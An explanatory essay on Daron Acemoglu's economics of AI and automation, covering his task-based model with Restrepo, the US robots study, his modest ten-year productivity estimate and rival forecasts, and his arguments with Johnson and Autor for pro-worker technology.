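# Daron Acemoglu on AI: Modest Growth and the Case for Redirecting Technology

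## How Acemoglu models automation, and what it does to wages

Daron Acemoglu is a Turkish-American economist who studies growth, political institutions and technology. He is an Institute Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, according to the Stone Center's profile *Daron Acemoglu*. He is faculty director of the center, which studies inequality and work at MIT. The Nobel was for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity, not AI. Acemoglu developed most of his work on automation with Pascual Restrepo, who was at Boston University when they wrote their best-known papers. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gains from new technology. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, has co-written more recent papers with Acemoglu.

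Acemoglu argues that AI will add far less to growth over ten years than the companies selling it expect, and that those companies focus too much on replacing workers and too little on making them more capable. Both claims rest on the same model of production, and much of the disagreement over his work is about what that model implies for wages.

### The task-based model

Economists long treated technology as a multiplier on what workers and machines produce together. In the standard version, wages rise in step with productivity, so the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays constant. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues point out in *AI and jobs* (2025) that such a model cannot explain why the labor share has fallen across advanced economies since the 1980s.

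Acemoglu and Restrepo model the economy as a set of tasks, arranged on a line in order of labor's comparative advantage. The tasks machines do best relative to people, such as repetitive welding, are at the left end, and those where people have the largest advantage are at the right. Capital, meaning machines and software, does every task to the left of a threshold somewhere between the two ends, and labor does the rest.

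In this model, automation means only that the threshold moves to the right and capital takes over tasks that people used to do. Giving a carpenter a better drill does not count. New tasks are activities that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. They extend the line at its right end.

Call the threshold I and the right end N. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo let each new task replace an obsolete one at the left, so the line always has length one and labor's share of tasks is N − I. In the simplest case every task takes an equal slice of spending, and the wage is

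W = (N − I) × (Y / L)

where Y is output and L is the number of workers. In words, the wage equals labor's share of tasks times output per worker. In this simple case labor's share of tasks is also its share of income.

Automation moves the two terms in opposite directions. When I rises, N − I shrinks, and the demand for labor falls because machines have taken over some of workers' tasks (the displacement effect). But firms automate to save money, and their lower costs expand the whole economy, which raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). The wage can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, but the labor share falls either way. New tasks raise both N − I and output per worker, so wages and the labor share both rise.

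The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a self-checkout till costs a supermarket nearly as much as a cashier, it still displaces the cashier but hardly lowers the price of groceries. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but saves so little that workers gain almost nothing from the resulting growth.

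As a hypothetical example, if automation cuts labor's share of tasks from 60% to 56%, output per worker must rise by 7.1% to keep the wage unchanged. A 1% rise would leave the wage about 5.7% lower, and a 10% rise would leave it about 2.7% higher. With a fixed stock of capital, the gain in output is roughly the share of tasks automated times the logarithm of the ratio of labor cost to machine cost. Machines would therefore have to do those tasks for less than a fifth of what labor costs to raise output per worker by 7.1%.

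In the model, automation always raises the wage if the return on capital stays constant, a qualification that popular accounts tend to omit. Under competition, prices match costs, and automation lowers the cost of production at existing wages and returns. If investors add machines until the return on capital is back at its old level, owners earn no more per unit of capital than before, so the saving must go to wages. Even so-so automation then raises wages, though only slightly, and the labor share still falls.

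So automation lowers the average wage only if capital is slow or costly to expand. The simple model has one kind of worker, but with several kinds, the average wage can rise while the workers whose tasks were automated earn less.

### What robots did to American wages

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) is the best-known test of the model. Industrial robots suit such a test because they are close to pure automation, doing the work of welders, painters and assemblers without an operator. From 1993 to 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers.

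An industry may automate because it is already in trouble, so simply comparing places with many and few robots would mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore took the growth of robot use in 19 industries and weighted it by how much each commuting zone, a local labor market, had depended on each industry before robots spread. They also used adoption rates from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, to separate advances in the technology from American circumstances. The method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents at the same time. They checked imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment, and none explained the result. The more exposed places had also not been following different trends between 1970 and 1990.

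One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in an exposed zone, compared with an unexposed one. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lost customers. The national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and from income on capital. MIT Sloan put the national total at about 400,000 jobs lost.

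The local figures deserve more confidence than the national ones. A comparison between places cannot detect a benefit that reaches every place equally, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to calculate the national effect from their model, using assumptions about trade between zones. The estimates also changed as the work developed. In the 2017 working paper, they gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. Unlike robots, other information technology and capital in general had no negative effect on jobs or pay. This fits the theory that automation is a special kind of technology, but it also means that the robot findings cannot be generalized to all technology.

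In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of groups who specialized in routine tasks in fast-automating industries. These declines are relative to other groups' wages, so the average wage could still have risen.

Other economists have found less harm from robots. Noah Smith, an economics blogger and persistent critic of Acemoglu, calls the robot study an outlier and in 2022 listed papers that reach the opposite conclusion. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves report that Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skill workers. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that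 new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing.

Some of this conflict arises because the studies compare different things. A firm that buys robots often grows and hires, but it may do so by taking business from rivals without robots, and a study of adopting firms alone will miss the rivals' losses. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern among French manufacturers in *Competing with Robots* (2020). The German result is harder to explain this way, since it also covers whole local labor markets. It suggests that the American job losses were one of several outcomes the same machines could have produced.

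Acemoglu more or less agrees. He says that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs and created new tasks when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. The model can still hold under that explanation, but the headline estimate then describes the United States in a certain period and is a weak guide to automation anywhere else.

### Cowen's objection, and the evidence on new work

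Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, raised a broader, historical challenge with Acemoglu in a July 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu had written in a new book that automation cuts the link between mass production and shared prosperity. Cowen thinks automation created that link, and points to the whole period since the Industrial Revolution as evidence. He said American wages are very high, and cited a recent study of France up to 2019, by Barany, Patel and Siegel, that finds no harm to the labor share from automation. In the United States, he said, the labor share has fallen from 62% to 60% if pay in company stock is counted, which might be unfortunate but is "hardly a tragedy."

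Acemoglu replied that the two of them were looking at different levels of the economy. He said dozens of papers show that automation lowers the labor share in firms and industries, as the theory predicts. Economy-wide data are harder to interpret because they also reflect other changes, above all the creation of new tasks. In his account, wages grew quickly from the 1940s to the 1970s because displaced workers could move into new kinds of work. He added that a lower labor share does not necessarily mean lower wages, and that he objects only to relying on automation alone.

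This reply needs evidence that new tasks supported postwar wages, and Acemoglu conceded that his own measures with Restrepo were not very good. He pointed to better ones from Autor and co-authors, and estimated that 40% to 50% of US work today depends on new tasks. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller tracked new job titles over eight decades and found that most current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940. They also matched occupations to patents, and found that innovations that complemented an occupation's output brought new kinds of work and raised demand for its workers, while innovations that automated its tasks did the reverse. This finding is more useful to Acemoglu than the count of new titles, which shows only that work changes, because it shows that the effect on workers depends on the type of technology.

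Cowen replied that new tasks often come from machines and computers themselves, and Acemoglu fully agreed. But if the same invention both destroys and creates tasks, society cannot simply choose to create more tasks and destroy fewer. The practical value of distinguishing between the two effects depends on how far they can be separated.

How much the labor share has fallen depends on what one counts. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official figures that show a drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, more than nine points compared with Cowen's two. Acemoglu set Cowen's number aside in the conversation and did not offer his own.

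Yet the same paper contains stronger support for Cowen than he used. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy there is a labor share that maximizes the wage, and that it depends only on capital per worker. Above that level, a fall in the labor share raises the wage because output grows by more than enough to compensate. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they study, and that in the United States a 1% fall in the labor share goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. They also estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

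This result challenges the view that a falling labor share proves workers are losing, and it comes from Acemoglu's collaborator Autor, working with Kausik. It doesn't show that automation is always good for workers. The estimate is an average over 65 years, so it may not hold for so-so automation, which by definition barely raises output. It also assumes competition. If the labor share fell because firms gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. They also warn that a rising average wage can hide losses in some sectors, and that more income for capital means more inequality as long as few people own much capital.

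### The birth-rate paper and the charge of contradiction

A July 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott seems to point the other way from the robot study. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* finds that lower birth rates went with faster growth per working-age person, despite the common fear that fewer young workers mean a weaker economy. Acemoglu and his coauthors attribute this to labor-saving technology.

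They relate birth rates in one year to growth that begins twenty years later, when those children reach working age. Across 107 countries, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 was associated with GDP per working-age adult about 23 log points (roughly 26%) higher after the fifty years from 1970 to 2020. Across 722 US commuting zones, the same difference in 1940 was associated with about 15 log points more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. Total output and total earnings did not fall, a point the Stone Center also stresses in *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026).

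The proposed mechanism is that firms short of young workers invest in machines to do those workers' tasks. Places with lower birth rates shifted toward high-tech industry and produced more labor-saving patents, although the evidence on automation patents is statistically firm only for the first decade. In a separate test using deaths in the Second World War, military deaths, which were mostly of young men, predict higher income per person decades later, while civilian deaths, which occurred across all ages, predict lower income. This suggests that a shortage of young people matters more than a smaller population, but the comparison covers only 31 countries.

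Smith doubts the findings themselves. When Acemoglu and colleagues add all their controls, such as education, urbanization and region, the fifty-year country estimate shrinks from 23 log points to 4 and loses statistical significance. The wage result for commuting zones falls from 15 log points to 7 but remains significant. Smith suspects that it reflects sorting: talented people and knowledge industries moved to places like Boston and San Francisco after 1970, for reasons unrelated to births in 1940. He also points out that "no negative impact" on total GDP overstates the case, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. These are good objections, and the wage evidence deserves more trust than the country evidence. Acemoglu also conceded to Cowen that nothing in the historical data is as large as the fertility decline now under way in China,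 so the past may not be a guide.

In August 2026, Smith also accused Acemoglu of contradicting himself. According to Smith, Acemoglu tells the public not to worry about aging, because automation will make up for it with higher productivity and wages, but also to worry a great deal about automation, because it lowers wages and adds little to productivity. Smith anticipates the defense that robots are a special case, and answers that the robot study would then be much less important than its reception suggested.

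Cowen had raised the same tension a month earlier. Acemoglu agreed that the new paper offers a more positive vision, and said automation is sometimes a response to a scarcity of workers, in which case it is very important for growth. He said both results come from the same task-based framework.

The answer is logically sound. In the robot study, the saving from a robot is one minus the ratio of its cost to the cost of a worker doing the same task. Scarcity makes labor more expensive, which increases the saving and moves automation away from the so-so kind. It also reduces displacement, since a firm that buys a robot for a welding job it cannot fill displaces nobody. The two papers are also connected. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's faster adoption of robots largely to its faster aging. On that reading, American industries adopted machines that had first spread where young workers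 were scarce, and used them in places where young workers were not scarce.

The answer is weaker as reassurance. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation lowers what an additional young worker contributes to output, and the gains go to capital and to older, skilled workers. The scarcity of young workers, on its own, raises their pay, so the net effect on them could be positive or negative. The commuting-zone results can't settle which, because their wage measure averages over age groups and can rise while young workers fall behind.

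For AI, much then depends on whether the shortages are in tasks that AI can do. Acemoglu told Cowen that he expects shortages especially in manual work. In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be well paid. Few of them are the manual jobs that aging societies struggle to fill. A hospital that uses software because it cannot hire enough nurses fits the hopeful paper, while a bank that uses it in place of junior analysts when graduates are looking for work fits the robot study better. The early evidence in the review is mixed. US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while in Denmark the effects were smaller than 1%.

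## How much growth AI will bring in ten years

How much workers gain from automation depends on how much money it saves, and Acemoglu expects AI to save little in its first decade. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output for given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He was replying to two much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. The McKinsey Global Institute thought that AI and other automation could together add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies.

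### The estimate, line by line

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how small technical improvements add up across an economy:

TFP gain ≈ (affected tasks' share of GDP) × (average cost saving in those tasks)

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. This calculation can leave out how the economy rearranges itself afterwards. In a competitive economy, firms already put labor and capital where they earn most, so shifting a little toward or away from bookkeeping gains almost nothing. The shortcut fails for large changes. If bookkeeping became 90% cheaper, it would no longer make up 2% of spending, and the total gain would depend on whether businesses wanted far more of it or just paid less for the same amount.

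Acemoglu fills in the formula with four numbers from other people's research. About 20% of US labor tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning AI could in principle do them or substantially help with them. The figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the activities in each occupation with help from the language model GPT-4. Acemoglu assumes that firms would profit from handing 23% of those exposed tasks to AI, based on a cost study by Svanberg and colleagues that covered only computer vision, software that interprets images.

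The labor saving, 27%, is the average of two experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to professionals doing writing tasks and found a gain of 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14% among customer service agents who received suggested replies from an AI tool. Since wages are only part of what a task costs, Acemoglu multiplies the saving by a labor share of 0.535. The sum is then:

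0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, the share of tasks affected

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, the average cost saving

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

An earlier draft, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), had a total of 0.71%, which matches a labor share of 0.57. Later re-estimates often keep the 0.57. Acemoglu also tried more generous inputs, but the total was still only around 0.9% when he included a trial in which programmers gained 56% or allowed for cheaper chips.

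Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. Hard-to-learn tasks have no objective measure, and the right decision depends on context, so a model learns mostly by copying people and will have trouble surpassing them. Acemoglu puts at most 73% of exposed tasks in the easy group and assumes the hard ones gain a quarter as much, which lowers the total to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative. The formula also leaves out the cost of reorganizing a firm around new software, and it includes every task that firms could profitably hand to AI, whether or not they do so within ten years.

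GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages investment. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. If firms invest as much as they did in earlier waves of automation, the upper bound is about 1.56%. He does not count the additional GDP growth from investment as a gain in welfare, because the extra investment requires people to consume less.

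### What the estimate leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks, helping people with tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, or creating new tasks. He estimates the effects of only the first two. He says new tasks could matter more for productivity, though he expects some of them to be harmful. He leaves out improvements to tasks already automated because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over.

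*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects most to this last omission, and the growth economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to take the objection seriously. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so when automation is gradual, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker. In their historical data, machines improved faster than labor by at least three percentage points a year across sectors, which compounds to about a third over a decade. Even if generative AI never touches a task that older software does, the tasks it takes over in 2025 will be already-automated tasks by 2030. A fixed saving of 27% leaves out any later improvement on those tasks, and this omission matters more the faster models improve.

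### Other economists' numbers

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a gain about ten times as large. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) got a gain thirty times as large.

| Estimate | Exposed | Profitable | Gain per task | Labor share | TFP or productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
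| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, baseline | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | all | 175% | 0.57 | 19.9% |

The largest difference between the first two rows is exposure. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study of which human abilities AI overlaps with, whereas Eloundou and colleagues looked at which tasks it could speed up. The broader measure probably includes many tasks in which AI helps only a little, so a 40% saving would be too high to apply to all of them. Aghion and Bunel also cite another task-based study that found 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

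Their criticism of the 23% is more convincing. That figure is for computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fell by 22% a year, one estimate of the trend in computing, about half of the exposed vision tasks would become profitable within ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, about 80% would. Acemoglu considered even a 10% yearly decline quite aggressive.

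That remark has held up poorly, because the price of getting an answer of a given quality from a model has fallen much faster than 10% a year. But that price is only part of the cost of automation. A firm that automates its invoices also has to pay to connect the model to its records, check the results and deal with the mistakes, and those costs fall much more slowly. Once the answer is nearly free, a further price cut hardly changes the firm's decision about whether to automate. Even so, the assumption that the profitable share will stay at 23% until 2034 is hard to defend.

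On the saving per task, Aghion and Bunel note that the customer service agents' gain rose from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months. Merali has newer and broader evidence from a preregistered experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some without AI and others with one of thirteen language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute in base pay, mainly a measure of speed, and graders rated their work higher. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8%.

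Other results from the same experiment favor Acemoglu. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although participants had only a basic chatbot and today's agents would probably do better. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7. People using those models scored about 4.3, no better than people using weak ones, so these users were making the models' work worse. If the same happens in offices, better models will raise output less than their own scores suggest, at least until firms let them work with less human editing.

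### Can a 175% gain go into the formula?

To reach 20%, Merali extends the 8% yearly improvement to the middle of the decade, which raises the 81% gain to 175%. Merali also drops the profitability factor, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. The estimate is then 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199.

This misuses a formula meant for small changes. A worker who is 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much per hour, so each task takes 64% less time. Hulten's theorem requires the cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%, whereas a productivity gain has no upper limit. The distinction matters little at 27% but a great deal at 175%, where using the 64% saving gives a total of 7.2%.

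Even that figure is approximate, because spending shares change when costs fall this far. If the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions, cutting costs by 7.2% allows about 7.8% more output. If each task instead keeps the same share of spending as it gets cheaper, the calculation uses the logarithm of 2.75, and output rises by about 12%. Using the end of the decade instead of its midpoint raises these gains to about 9% and 18%, respectively. With fixed proportions, a 20% gain is impossible because exposed labor makes up only about 11% of total costs. Doing all of that work instantly and for free would raise output by less than 13%.

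Restoring the profitable share of one half and keeping the midpoint gives roughly 4% to 6%. That is still six to nine times Acemoglu's estimate, and it is close to what others have found using different methods. The OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, or 2.5% to 6% over ten years, after allowing for links between sectors and changes in demand. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended that work to the G7 countries under slow, medium and fast adoption, and found 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of labor productivity growth in the most exposed economies. On the labor productivity measure, Haskel and Corrado put Acemoglu's figure at 0.12 points and McKinsey's at 3.5.

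For *Estimating productivity gains*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had the model estimate how long the work in 100,000 customer conversations would have taken without AI. The average saving was 80%, which they converted to logarithms, avoiding the problem above. They calculated that if the whole US economy adopted existing models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by 1.1%. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and the estimate ignores time users spend checking and correcting output after the conversation ends. It also depends on which tasks are counted. In a January 2026 update, Anthropic reported that including every rare task in a larger sample would have raised the figure to about 5 points a year.

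According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic's researchers then lowered their estimate of the gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year after allowing for the model's failures, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for tasks that AI cannot speed up.

### Bottlenecks and science

That last adjustment comes from an older dispute among growth theorists. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that progress depends more on essential things that are hard to improve than on what an economy does well. A home inspector with AI writes the report in minutes but still has to drive to the house. As the fast tasks become cheaper, the slow ones take up more of the time and money, and speeding up the fast ones further adds less and less.

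Economists who expect explosive growth think AI will eventually do the slow tasks as well. Acemoglu cites the example of Korinek and Suh, whose baseline scenario has GDP doubling in ten years. The two sides mostly agree on the mechanism but disagree about how many essential tasks will still need people in the 2030s. The 2024 formula cannot be used to predict that number because it takes the list of exposed tasks as given.

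A larger effect seems most likely to come from science. Acemoglu left it out of his estimate because he did not expect AI to bring large-scale advances within ten years by changing how science works. That judgment held for about two years in mathematics, where AI has since proved major open problems. But most research that raises GDP needs a laboratory, a clinical trial or a factory, which mathematical proofs do not.

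Aghion and Bunel give the example of new materials: AI can suggest millions of them, but researchers must still test them in experiments. If ideas arrive faster than laboratories can check them, testing limits how fast research advances. Even a partial speedup in research could matter a great deal in the long run. Aghion and Bunel also point out that automating production raises growth only until everyone has adopted the technology, while automating the search for ideas could raise it permanently.

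### What the productivity figures can show so far

US labor productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947 and by 1.8% since 2019, according to figures in Anthropic's analysis. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that roughly two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, productivity was about 1.9 percentage points above its 2015 to 2019 trend, or around 0.7 points a year.

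Not all of that should be credited to AI, because labor productivity also rises when workers have more equipment, and businesses changed a good deal after the pandemic for other reasons. Firms themselves report much smaller gains. In one survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026, yet most managers saw no change in sales per employee over the previous three years. Managers may miss small gains, and many of these firms had used AI for only part of that time. Speeding up one task also may not speed up the whole job. Trials of single tasks have mostly found savings of 14% to 56%, but Anthropic acknowledges a randomized trial covering whole software features that found no time saved.

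National figures are also a poor test of Acemoglu's estimate in particular, because he predicts only about 0.06 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations and later revisions. If growth stays near its old rate while adoption spreads, the same figures could fairly soon count against a forecast like Goldman's. Telling Acemoglu's estimate apart from the OECD's will take several more years.

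### "A little bit, but not radically"

On Conversations with Tyler in July 2026, Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise the estimate, given how fast the models and Anthropic's revenue were growing. Acemoglu said he would change the numbers "a little bit, but not radically," and keep the method. Models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, but the applications built on them, which most businesses need before they can use AI widely, had developed more slowly.

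Acemoglu gave no new figure. Raising only the profitable share in his formula, from 23% to 50%, would give about 1.4% over ten years. Also assuming a 40% labor saving would give about 2.1%, which is triple his original estimate but still below the OECD's range.

Cowen suggested a higher benchmark, the computing boom from 1995 to 1998, when he said productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point. He would be shocked if AI did not raise it by as much. Acemoglu replied that this would be "an amazing thing," but that the boom followed some twenty years of investment. Productivity growth was not especially fast when averaged over about 1980 to 2008. He expects the same pattern between 2024 and 2034, with one or two years of very rapid growth.

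The reply is fair about the long build-up but less convincing about how short the boom was. Aghion and Bunel put US labor productivity growth at 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, and 1.0% in the decade after that, so the boom lasted about twelve years. They also draw the opposite lesson from history about timing. Factories took around thirty years to benefit from electricity because owners first had to rebuild them around small motors. Modern machine learning dates from the 1990s, so a similar delay would put the gains in the next few years. A single analogy cannot establish when the delay began, but half a percentage point a year is well within the range of the better estimates, and Acemoglu's case against it now rests mainly on slow adoption.

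Acemoglu said he would change his mind if, within two or three years, AI agents made it easy to build applications that small and medium-sized firms can buy off the shelf, which he called a game-changer. The next evidence to look for would be savings in trials that follow whole jobs, including time spent checking and fixing the output, since savings on single tasks are no longer in much doubt. The deciding evidence would then be total factor productivity in industries that use AI, such as insurance, retail and health care, rather than those that sell it. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year in those industries, sustained for about five years, would be very hard to reconcile with a small revision.

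## Whether technology can be redirected toward workers

Acemoglu's growth estimate mostly takes the current uses of AI as given. He also argues that companies could build AI differently, and that workers would be better off if they did. He and Johnson made the historical case in *Power and Progress*. With Autor, they have since defined the technology they want and proposed policies to encourage it.

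### The argument of *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that whatever raises output per worker also raises wages. Their reason is the displacement effect. In a mill with nearly automatic looms, each worker produces far more cloth, but the owner has little reason to hire another worker.

*Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) restates the book's two conditions for shared gains. Technology has to raise demand for labor, either by creating new tasks or by expanding other industries that need people. Workers also need the power to claim a share, through the vote and collective bargaining, because an employer who can monitor or coerce them may keep the whole gain.

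The book also argues that the people who choose a technology follow their own vision of it and persuade others to share it. Acemoglu and Johnson think the dominant vision in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. Smith, in *Book review*, was not convinced that innovation needs steering away from automation. Farrell (2024) defended the book against Smith in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*. The main argument of that reply, quoted in *Power, Persuasion, and Influence in The Valley* (2024), is that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to be heard than others, and that this is a form of power.

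### Cotton workers in early industrial Britain

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795. The machines displaced people who spun at home, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand. Thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up the handloom, and weavers prospered from about 1780 to 1800.

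Then factories automated weaving too. Within a few decades, power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers, and the people who ran the looms were fewer and earned less. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about conditions in weaving, demonstrated for political reform in Manchester, and the authorities used force to disperse them.

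Prosperity spread more widely only after about 1850. By then railways were paying above-average wages, new manufacturing industries needed technical workers, and offices needed clerks and accountants.

Economic historians agree that weavers' pay collapsed, but they still argue about average wages across the whole economy. The case therefore shows that a large group can lose for decades while its industry booms, but not that workers as a whole lost. It also cannot separate the effects of the book's two conditions, since the weavers had neither good alternatives nor political power.

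The economist Paul Seabright (2024), reviewing the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, objected that we can diagnose a technology's effects once it has arrived but can hardly predict them, and that the book does not openly address this problem. The history of the cotton industry supports his objection. Weavers prospered when spinning was automated, then were ruined when weaving was automated too. In 1819, when weavers' pay had been falling for more than a decade, David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. He changed his mind in print two years later. Railways created jobs for clerks, but nobody built them for that purpose. This history is good evidence that the type of technology matters to workers, but weaker evidence that a government could have picked the right type in advance.

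### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task, which pays well only if it is both needed and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

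They sort technologies into five kinds, all of which raise productivity:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
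| Expertise-leveling | A blood-oxygen meter that lets a technician do work that once needed a lab and a doctor or nurse | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises |

A better tool does not always help the worker who uses it. If electricians can wire a building in half the time but customers want only slightly more wiring, there is less work for electricians and their pay may fall. Technology that creates new tasks avoids this problem because it adds demand for know-how that few people have yet, so Acemoglu and colleagues call only this kind unambiguously pro-worker.

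Their main illustration is three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors to direct someone with no special training through each repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for specialized skills, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second, the AMT Assistant, suggests tests and procedures based on photographs, data and notes that a trained mechanic uploads. The mechanic uses experience to judge these suggestions and can take on rarer and harder faults.

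Even the Assistant does not fully pass the test, because it also lets junior mechanics compete for work that only senior mechanics used to do. Only the third tool fully passes, because it trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to compete with. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are rare, and that a later version of the tool could create new competition for the mechanics the first version trained.

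New tasks can also go to people other than the workers whom automation displaces. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in skilled factory and office jobs, where machines were also taking over tasks. After 1980, it was mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often required a degree that displaced workers did not have. "Unambiguously pro-worker" is therefore too strong, unless it refers to workers as a whole.

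The real examples in the paper are harder to classify than the imaginary ones. One is an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider potentially pro-worker. They do not think the same of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two tools use much the same technology and differ in what the employer intends. If so, inspecting the software is not enough to tell whether a tool is pro-worker.

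### Do markets build too little of it?

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that firms are investing too little in pro-worker tools, but they say that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence is anecdotal. One objection is that firms should already want these tools if they are so productive.

They consider whether such tools are less profitable than automation, but doubt that this is the full explanation. They argue that software that works alone must be nearly flawless, while a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong. This was a better argument when models were weaker. In Merali's experiment with professional tasks, people using the best models did worse on analytical work than those models did alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research in which some combinations of people and AI performed worse than either by itself. Collaboration has to be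 designed well to outperform automation, which keeps improving.

Their other explanations are misaligned incentives, path dependence and ideology. Economists say a market has failed when firms pursuing profit leave society with less than it could have had, so a widespread mistake or an unequal outcome is not by itself a market failure.

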